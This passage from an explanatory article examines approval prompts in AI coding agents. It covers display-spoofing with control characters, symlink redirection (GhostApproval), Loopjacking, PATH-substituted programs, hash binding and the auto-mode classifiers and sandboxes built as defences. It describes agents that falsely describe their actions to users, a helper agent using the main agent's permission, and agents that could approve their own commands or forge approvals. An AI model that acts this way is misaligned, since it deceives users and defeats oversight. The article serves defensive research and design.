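The most obvious drawback of removing all escape sequences is losing colour, such as the red and green that make test results and file comparisons easier to read. AtomCode makes a reasonable compromise by colouring its own text and accepting no colours from outside. A tool can likewise add its own colours to a command after escaping it.

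If a tool deletes control characters before it saves a log, an investigator can't recover them. If it saves escaped text, other programs that read the log may not find what they expect. It is better to save the original text in a format that writes control characters as codes and allows them to be restored exactly, as Claude Code's JSON output does. Any program that displays the log should then escape the text again.

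The hardest problem to avoid is that escaping characters can make commands unreadable for people who don't work in English. In its basic form, `cat -v` shows even "é" as `M-CM-)`, so a French file name becomes difficult to read and a Chinese one impossible. *stdisplay*, a set of tools for safely printing untrusted text, also sanitises non-ASCII characters. This is defensible for a security tool, but in an AI tool it would make prompts useless to many users, who might then approve commands without reading them.

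A tool can't remove every invisible character, because Persian and Hindi words may contain zero-width characters, as do some emoji. Until version 2.1.335, Claude Code couldn't find a saved session by name if the name contained such a character, according to Releasebot. A prompt can print letters from every alphabet normally and put a small mark wherever an invisible character occurs. The mark looks untidy in a Persian folder name, but the name stays readable, and a mark after `ls notes` would give the user a reason to check the command.

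### Harmless tests

Developers can try these inputs in a folder that contains nothing important. For any of the first seven, refusing the command is also a correct result.

| Test input | What the prompt should show |
|---|---|
| `ls notes`, a carriage return, `ls music` | Both commands, with a mark between them |
| `ls notes`, five backspaces, `music` | Both folder names and five marks |
| `ls`, a space, an instruction for red text, `notes` (once with ESC, once with C1) | A mark or code, and no red text |
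| `ls notes`, the opening of an OSC sequence that never ends, `music` | The word `music` |
| `ls notes`, 300 spaces, `&& pwd` | `pwd`, without any need to guess that it is there |
| A comment on one line and `pwd` on the next | Both lines |
| `ls notes` and a zero-width space | A mark after `notes` |
| The two arguments `ls` and `my notes` | `my notes` as a single argument |
| `ls` and a folder with a Persian or Hindi name | A readable name |

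A developer should also test each input in the description, the tool title and the file path, in both a wide and a narrow window. To check the copy sent to the shell, the developer can replace the shell with a small program that records what it receives, then compare the record with the original character by character.

Users can run a simpler version by creating an empty folder whose name contains a control sequence for red text, then asking the tool to list it in manual mode. Red letters in the prompt mean the tool is letting control sequences through, while an ordinary-looking name with no mark means it is deleting them.

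If the terminal has overwritten part of a command, copying the command from the screen won't recover that text, but the tool's session record may contain it. Classmethod found that Claude Code saves its sessions in `~/.claude/projects/` as JSON, with one record per line. JSON writes carriage returns and ESC characters as visible codes, so a user who opens a session file in a text editor can see the text hidden in the prompt.

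## How can an approval be tied to the action that is carried out?

Even when a prompt shows every character of a command, the user may not know what the command does. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains, and a file name can point to a different file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. An approval therefore protects the user only if the prompt shows what the command will affect and the tool then runs exactly that command.

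### File names that lead elsewhere

A symbolic link is a file that contains only the path of another file, so a program that writes to the link normally changes the other file. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described how these links undermined six AI coding assistants. The flaw concerns file edits, not how a terminal displays text.

Wiz built a project in which an apparent settings file was a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer. The project's README asked for an addition to the settings file. When the user asked the assistant to set up the project, it followed the README and changed the sensitive file. The assistants differed in what they showed the user:

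| Assistant | What the user saw |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | A question that gave only the link's name, `project_settings.json` |
| Cursor | The proposed change, under the link's name |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button, after the write |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the write |
| Augment | No request for approval at all |

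In Claude Code's case, the model's reasoning identified the target as a shell configuration file, but the approval prompt shown to the user left this out.

Wiz recommends that tools follow the link before they show the prompt, display the true target, and warn the user if it is outside the project. They should write nothing to disk until the user agrees. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed their products. From version 2.1.173, Claude Code also follows links and warns before writing to sensitive files, although Anthropic disputed that the earlier behaviour was a flaw. Wiz knew of no fix for Augment or Windsurf when it published.

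A tool needs a file's true path for its permission rules as well as its prompts. GitLab Advisory Database's *Claude Code has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) reports that Claude Code could use a symbolic link to read a file the user had blocked. A tool also has to recheck where a link points just before it writes, because someone could change the target while the user is reading the prompt.

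### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI tools existed. A digital signature covers the bytes of a document, but the signer sees only what a program displays from those bytes. If the program displays something different, the signature is valid for a document the signer never read. The requirement that the displayed document match the signed one is called "what you see is what you sign".

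Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, are designed to meet this requirement. The wallet shows payment details directly on its own screen, so malicious software on the computer can't alter them. European rules for remote payments are similar, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the approval code must be linked to both, and a change to either cancels the code.

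Weng applied the idea to AI tools and found two complications. In a wallet, a trusted part draws the text, and the attacker controls the computer around it. In an AI tool, the agent often writes the summary itself, and an attacker may control the agent. A payment is also easy to read once the device has decoded it, but a command may contain encoded text or start a script whose name doesn't show what it does. Something other than the agent has to work out what such a command does.

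### Weng's four conditions

Weng's definition of consent integrity, published in June 2026, relies on a mediator, a trusted program that stands between the agent and the system. The definition has four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | The mediator draws the prompt from the real action, not from the agent's account of it | A prompt that shows only the model's description, "Run the test suite", for some other command |
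| Faithfulness | The prompt states the facts that matter for security, even if the command encodes them | A link shown without its target |
| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it | The Deno script that replaced the prompt's heading |
| Binding to execution | No other action can run under the approval | Sample code that changes `/tmp` to `/tmp/sandbox` after the user agrees |

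Weng lists the facts a prompt has to reveal to be faithful, including network connections and their destinations, running code fetched from the network, reading passwords or keys, permanently destroying data, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the project. Showing control characters as visible marks helps with truthful rendering but reveals none of these facts.

No program can work all this out for every command. For instance, it may be impossible to tell what a compiled program does until it runs. Weng therefore accepts a weaker version of the condition, in which the mediator reports what it can establish and marks everything else as uninspectable. The user may then have to decide whether to approve an unexplained command, but the prompt never presents it as safe.

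### One changed character

Weng's prototype enforces the last condition with a hash, a short value that a program calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal digits from an input of any length. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

A tool can use a hash like this:

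1. Write the action down as a structured record, with the program, each argument and the folder.
2. Calculate the hash of the record.
3. Draw the prompt from the same record.
4. If the user agrees, store the hash with the approval.
5. Just before running anything, calculate the hash of the action that is about to run, and refuse it if the two hashes differ.

Suppose a user approves `ls notes` in a folder called `work`, for one use:

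| Action about to run | Folder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls notes` | `work` | It runs |
| `ls note` | `work` | Refused, because one character is missing |
| `ls notes` | `private` | Refused, because the folder has changed |
| `ls notes`, a second time | `work` | Refused, because the approval is used up |

The hash alone can't detect the repeat in the last row, because the action is the same. The tool also has to mark each approval as used.

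The record must keep the arguments separate, because two different argument lists can produce the same hash when joined with spaces. The tool must also write the same action the same way every time. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimal numbers would have hashed differently if a program in another language had checked the hashes from Microsoft's approval toolkit. Such a mismatch blocks a legitimate action, which is annoying but safe.

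Hashing the wrong copy, such as OpenClaw's trimmed text, is more dangerous. If the prompt misrepresents the command, a hash will tie the user's approval to a command they never saw.

A simple tool that runs the frozen original may not need a hash. A hash becomes useful when the approval is sent or stored outside the running program, such as when the user answers on a phone or the task resumes the next day.

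### Binding in released products

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw now prepares one plan for the command, stores it with the approval and runs the stored plan. The plan specifies the exact argument list and, where possible, the location of the program to be run. If anyone changes the command, folder, agent or session before the plan runs, OpenClaw rejects the run.

OpenClaw also tries to cover scripts. If a command runs a single script file and that file changes after approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it. If it can't identify exactly one file, it denies the request. OpenClaw gives package scripts as an example, so this rule affects some ordinary commands, such as `npm test`. In these cases, it recommends a sandbox, a separate machine or an explicit decision to trust the command.

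OpenClaw's developers arrived at this design after several flaws. GitHub Advisory Database's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) describes one in which the prompt might show `jq --version`, which only prints a version number. The full command would first have run another program, which an attacker could have placed in the project folder. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the full argument list and kept the shorter text only as an extra preview.

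Other products still let the action change after approval. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) tested Agno AgentOS, a system for running AI agents, with mock payments. An administrator approved a transfer of 20 units. The requesting user, who had no approval rights, then continued the task with a transfer of 2,000 units to a different destination, and Agno carried it out. Kumar reports seven affected releases, the last of them 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on version 3.1.3, and the attack still worked. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents rejected the changed action in both studies.

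Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such systems and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so the results are weak evidence about the command-line tools most developers use.

### The same command, a different effect

Binding an approval to a command can't help when the command runs exactly as written but does more than its text suggests. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this on Claude Code with harmless traps and no prompt injection.

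In one test, Wang gave Claude Code standing permission for `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of chosen changes to the project's history. The project had a hook, a script that Git runs before each commit, and it added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included notes that the user had not meant to save. In 8 of those 9, the command matched the approved text character for character.

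In another test, Wang placed a different program named `cat` where the shell would find it before the real one. Claude Code had permission to use `cat` to read files, and in all 20 runs the substitute ran and changed a file. Because Wang set these traps deliberately, the results show that such side effects can occur but don't measure how often users encounter them.

Wang then built a stricter form of hash binding that used a secret key and whose record also covered the person, the session and the agent that made the request. This stopped a helper agent from using a permission meant for the main agent, which had happened in 18 of 19 runs without the protection. Against the hook, it stopped only one of the nine cases, the one where the model had added a second command after the approved one. The prototype kept the key in a file that the agent could read, so an agent that found the key could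 have forged approvals.

An approval prompt that shows each program's full path would expose the substitute `cat`. Hooks are harder to handle because one command may trigger many scripts. The tool can look for these scripts and describe what they do, but that requires the kind of analysis Weng tried to build.

### Weng's tests

Weng wrote a prototype mediator of about 500 lines and tested it on two public collections of commands. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files, and tldr-pages contains examples of normal use.

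| | Documented abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commands | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Prompted the user | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype prompted the user for 90.0% of the abuses, but it prompted even more often for normal commands, so the 90.0% doesn't show that it detects abuse well. It named a specific danger in only 405 of the 1,330 abuses, about 30%. For the other 792 that it flagged, it reported only that it couldn't determine what the command would do. It gave the same warning for most harmless commands, so a user would learn almost nothing from it.

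Both error rates depend mainly on the prototype's list of trusted programs. The prototype lets a command through without a prompt only if the program is on the list and it detects nothing dangerous in how the command uses that program. Most programs aren't on the list, so most normal commands trigger a prompt. All 133 abuses that got through without a prompt used a program on the list. Adding programs to the list would reduce needless prompts but let more abuses through.

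Some of the silent passes matter less than others. In 85 cases the command wrote to a temporary folder, and in eight it did something harmless, such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would be dangerous only if a later command used them. Weng counts the remaining 21 as real gaps, such as ways to start other programs from inside a text editor.

Weng lowered the silent-pass rate from 15.0% to 10.0% by adding further checks, including one for writes outside the project. Both rates were measured on the same collection, so the lower one may be slightly too low.

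On a small test set that Weng wrote, the prototype showed or flagged the danger in all 22 malicious cases and raised no alarm on ten harmless ones. It also refused all three commands that Weng swapped after approval, which confirms that the hash comparison works but little else. These results are weaker evidence because Weng wrote both the prototype and the tests. Weng acknowledges that an earlier version also had a perfect score on its own test set while missing common abuses.

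Weng assumed two of the most important parts without building them: the interception of every action and a display that the agent can't draw on. If an agent can start a program without going through the mediator, neither the analysis nor the hash has any effect. The tests used a simulated attacker instead of a real AI tool, and no people took part.

### Where the prompt appears

A shared terminal makes a poor trusted path, and Weng rates it the weakest option. The tool can clean the text it prints, but a command the user approved earlier may still be running in the background with access to the same terminal. That command could wait for the next prompt and then draw over it, and those characters would not pass through the tool's filter. The user's answer also arrives through the terminal, so the tool can't confirm that a "y" came from the keyboard.

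A tool can reduce the risk by not connecting the commands it runs to the terminal, and instead collecting their output and printing a cleaned copy. This works only if the commands can't reconnect to the terminal themselves, which a sandbox has to prevent. The alternative is to show the prompt somewhere else:

| Place | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate window | Control characters and other output in the terminal | Another program on the same account may imitate or cover the window |
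| Operating-system dialog | Imitation and covering, if the system reserves the screen for the dialog | The tool may supply misleading text |
| Second device | Tampering with the computer's screen | The device shows whatever the sending program tells it |

#### Separate windows

OpenClaw can use a separate Mac app to show the approval prompt and run the command. This moves the prompt out of the terminal, but a separate window can still cut text short, as OpenClaw's 240-character dialog did.

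Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar approval prompt for a web browser that an AI agent controls. The prompt appears in the browser's own frame, which a web page can't alter. It shows the recipient, the amount and other details from the form the agent is about to submit, and the browser checks them again just before sending. Attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of attempts without this protection, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The protected agents still completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The benchmark had only 24 scenarios, and the design assumes that the operating system is safe. A terminal has no equivalent of the browser's frame, so a command-line tool would need a helper app to do the same.

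#### Operating-system dialogs

An operating-system dialog can offer stronger protection. Windows, for example, can show its administrator prompt on a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't draw on. But such dialogs usually have room for little more than a program's name, so a developer might have to shorten a long shell command to fit.

#### Second devices

Kodathala and colleagues put the approval prompt on the user's phone. A program on a separate machine receives the agent's request, writes the prompt from it, and asks the phone to sign its hash. The program then runs the stored request, even if the agent later sends a different one.

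They compared this prompt with one that contained only the agent's description, using 609 simulated attacks in which the agent falsely described what it was doing. A simulated user who checked the prompt against the original task let through 54% of the attacks when shown only the description and 3% when shown the full prompt. But a simulated user who believed the description whenever it was visible let through 54% with either prompt. Removing the description from the full prompt reduced this to 5%. This is a good reason to hide the agent's one-line description, or at least to place it below the command.

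The researchers also asked 15 language models to approve or refuse requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the full prompt. In one example, an agent sent a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved the agent's description but refused the full prompt, which listed both recipients. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used placeholder text in place of real messages. The study included no human users, so it can't show how many people would have noticed the stranger's address.

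Asking for approval on a phone instead of in a trusted dialog on the same computer made no measurable difference. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered to allow similar requests in future. The close match was to be expected, because the simulated attacks never tampered with the computer's screen. Kodathala and colleagues consider a phone worthwhile if the computer itself may be compromised, or if someone may later need proof of what the user approved.

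Unlike a hardware wallet, the part of the phone that signs the approval doesn't display what it is signing, so the user depends on a web page to show the right request. A malicious page could show one request and obtain a signature for another.

OpenClaw can forward its approval prompts to chat services such as Slack and Telegram, which many people read on a phone. The chat is a trusted path only if the agent can't post in it as the user. OpenClaw accepts answers only from authorised accounts, but an agent with access to one of those accounts can approve its own commands.

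## How much protection should depend on a person reading the prompt?

Tool makers disagree about who is at fault when a user approves a misleading prompt. The clearest exchange followed GhostApproval, Wiz's finding that a symbolic link could make AI coding assistants change a file other than the one they named.

### The argument over GhostApproval

Wiz sent its report to Anthropic on 14 February 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that the scenario was outside its threat model, the set of attacks Claude Code is designed to withstand. In its view, the user had made the decision by trusting the folder at the start of the session and then approving the edit. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the same kind of behaviour as a flaw and released fixes between 22 May and 5 June.

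Wiz counters that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file but the edit goes to another, the user never had a chance to refuse the real edit. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question, but it notes that most of the companies chose to fix the problem.

Wiz has the better argument. Trusting a folder can't count as approving every later edit, because Claude Code's manual mode still asks about edits in trusted folders, which would be pointless if the first answer were enough. Approving the edit at the prompt doesn't count as consent either, since the user approved a different edit from the one the tool made. The tool can also follow a link instantly, while the user would have to leave the prompt and check each file by hand. Anthropic's position is stronger when the prompt is accurate, because someone who opens a stranger's project and runs its tests has taken a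 risk that no display can remove.

Anthropic gave a different account on 7 July, the day before Wiz published. It told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. But Wiz's table lists Claude Code 2.1.42 as affected, and that later version should have included the warning. The published exchange doesn't explain the discrepancy. The first warning may have missed the case Wiz tested, or the table may be wrong.

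In 2025 the security company Checkmarx also found that attackers could make approval dialogs misleading. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic classed the reports as informational. Microsoft closed the report it received without a fix because the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. These responses leave much of the responsibility for spotting a misleading prompt to the person reading it.

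### How people handle prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Most proposed commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic compares this rate with users' responses to the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. The difference may mean that users review prompts less carefully than plans, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach.

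Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 got past both.

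The testers also seemed to tire. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Anthropic was also testing the case for its own product. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and a developer working on a real project might well refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

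Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review.

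Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
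| Checking unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People can sensibly respond by saving their attention for risky requests, but this only works if the prompt shows which requests are risky. A display trick can make a destructive command look like a routine search, so people skim it.

Other users turn prompts off because there are so many. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information, with some overlap.

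People may do better with fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance. The group that approved each action blocked slightly more of the seven than the automatic reviewer did, but the difference could be due to chance.

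The standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than one-by-one approval. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

#### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured how often people notice that a command's displayed text differs from what runs. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command was in plain view. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes 960 decisions by 80 volunteers, but its four displays differ in how much information they give, not in whether that information is false. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects, but these were in the agent's work, not in an approval prompt.

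Nobody can notice a perfect forgery by reading the prompt, so a study of whether people notice forgeries would be useful only for imperfect ones, which leave an odd gap, a garbled line or an ellipsis. The study could also test whether people stop when they see a mark such as `^M`. There is little reason to expect that they would, since most of Anthropic's testers approved an openly dangerous command. This favours tools that refuse commands containing control characters over tools that mark the characters and rely on the user to notice.

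### When software approves the command

Anthropic responded by taking most routine approvals away from the user through auto mode. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

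The classifier, the second model that reviews actions, receives the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations, the descriptions attached to commands, and the output of tools. A quick first check either lets an action through or passes it to a slower check that reasons about it. Many actions, including ordinary file edits inside the project, never reach the classifier.

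Screen rendering can't mislead this classifier because it reads the command as a string. A carriage return doesn't overwrite any of that string, and 232 spaces don't push any of it out of view. The classifier also doesn't receive the description, so a false one has no effect. Look-alike letters may still mislead it, because the model has to recognise that a familiar-looking web address contains a letter from another alphabet.

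The classifier can still be wrong about what a command will do. Like the user, it is shown the command `npm test` but not the contents of a test script that was already in the project. If the user has a narrow allow rule for `npm test`, the command would skip the classifier. Symbolic links need a separate check, which prompts the user for approval when a link leads from an ordinary path to a protected one. The classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude, which a stranger may have written if the project was downloaded.

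#### Error rates

In Anthropic's first published results, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic checkers approved a much larger share of out-of-scope actions: 54% in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

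These rates differ so much partly because the tests counted different things as mistakes. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose. Only deleting the user's own files counts as correct, but the checker has no way to detect that limit. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier tools. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%. The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

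This is the best argument for keeping the user involved, because the user knows what the request was meant to cover. Anthropic found a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users can reduce the problem by stating limits in the request, such as "delete only my own files, and only in the test environment". When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

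Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using the versions available in July 2026. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effect. Codex's automatic reviewer made a clearer difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

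#### The prompts that remain

In auto mode, Claude Code still asks the user for approval when an ask rule applies, and it goes back to prompting after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user sees fewer prompts, but a larger share of them concern actions that the classifier has blocked or that the user wanted to check personally. If the terminal displays a command falsely, the user could approve an action that the classifier had correctly blocked.

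Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment, which tested people who were routinely clicking through prompts, not people who had set out to examine one important command. It is not yet known whether users read prompts more carefully once prompts become rare.

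### When a misleading command gets through

A sandbox can limit the damage after both the user and the classifier have made a mistake. It doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the command, because the operating system blocks certain actions while the command runs. Suppose a user approves what looks like `ls notes`, but the command has a hidden second part. With the default limits in Claude Code's shell sandbox, as Anthropic describes them, the outcome depends on what that part tries to do:

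| Hidden action | What the sandbox does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change a file outside the project | Blocks it | The user may have granted access to that folder |
| Send data to an unapproved site | Blocks it | Data can leave through an approved site, such as github.com |
| Read private files elsewhere on the computer | Mostly allows it | The contents can enter the model's input |
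| Change or delete project files | Allows it | Work is lost, or altered code runs later outside the sandbox |

The sandbox is therefore better at protecting the rest of the computer than the project itself. Keeping a recent copy of the project elsewhere makes deletion much less serious. Users can also protect most passwords and keys stored in files by blocking sandboxed commands from reading anything in the home folder except the project.

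This sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's own file-editing tools, so it would not have stopped the edits in GhostApproval. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine also restricts file tools, MCP servers and hooks, according to Anthropic's *sandbox environments*. Even then, a command can leak any data it can read if it has network access, and can alter the project if the folder is writable.

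Two fallbacks can weaken the sandbox's protection. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which in manual mode brings the user back to an approval prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. Users can turn off both fallbacks in the settings.

When Google replied to Tracebit in July 2025 about the padding flaw in Gemini CLI, it said the tool's security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing" and that users without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. Tracebit had run its test in the default mode, which had no sandbox, and the warning was on the screen throughout. A sandbox would have prevented the theft of the environment variables only if it had also blocked the outgoing connection.

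Google's reply has the same weakness as Anthropic's reply to Wiz. If the main protection is off until the user acts on a warning, safety still depends on someone reading the screen. Users can also easily stop noticing a warning that never goes away. Claude Code's shell sandbox is also off until the user switches it on.

Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode can work together. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default, so Claude lists the sites a command needs, and auto mode's classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code lets only that command reach those sites. A hidden attempt to contact any other site should fail, even if the classifier misjudged the command and the user never saw it.
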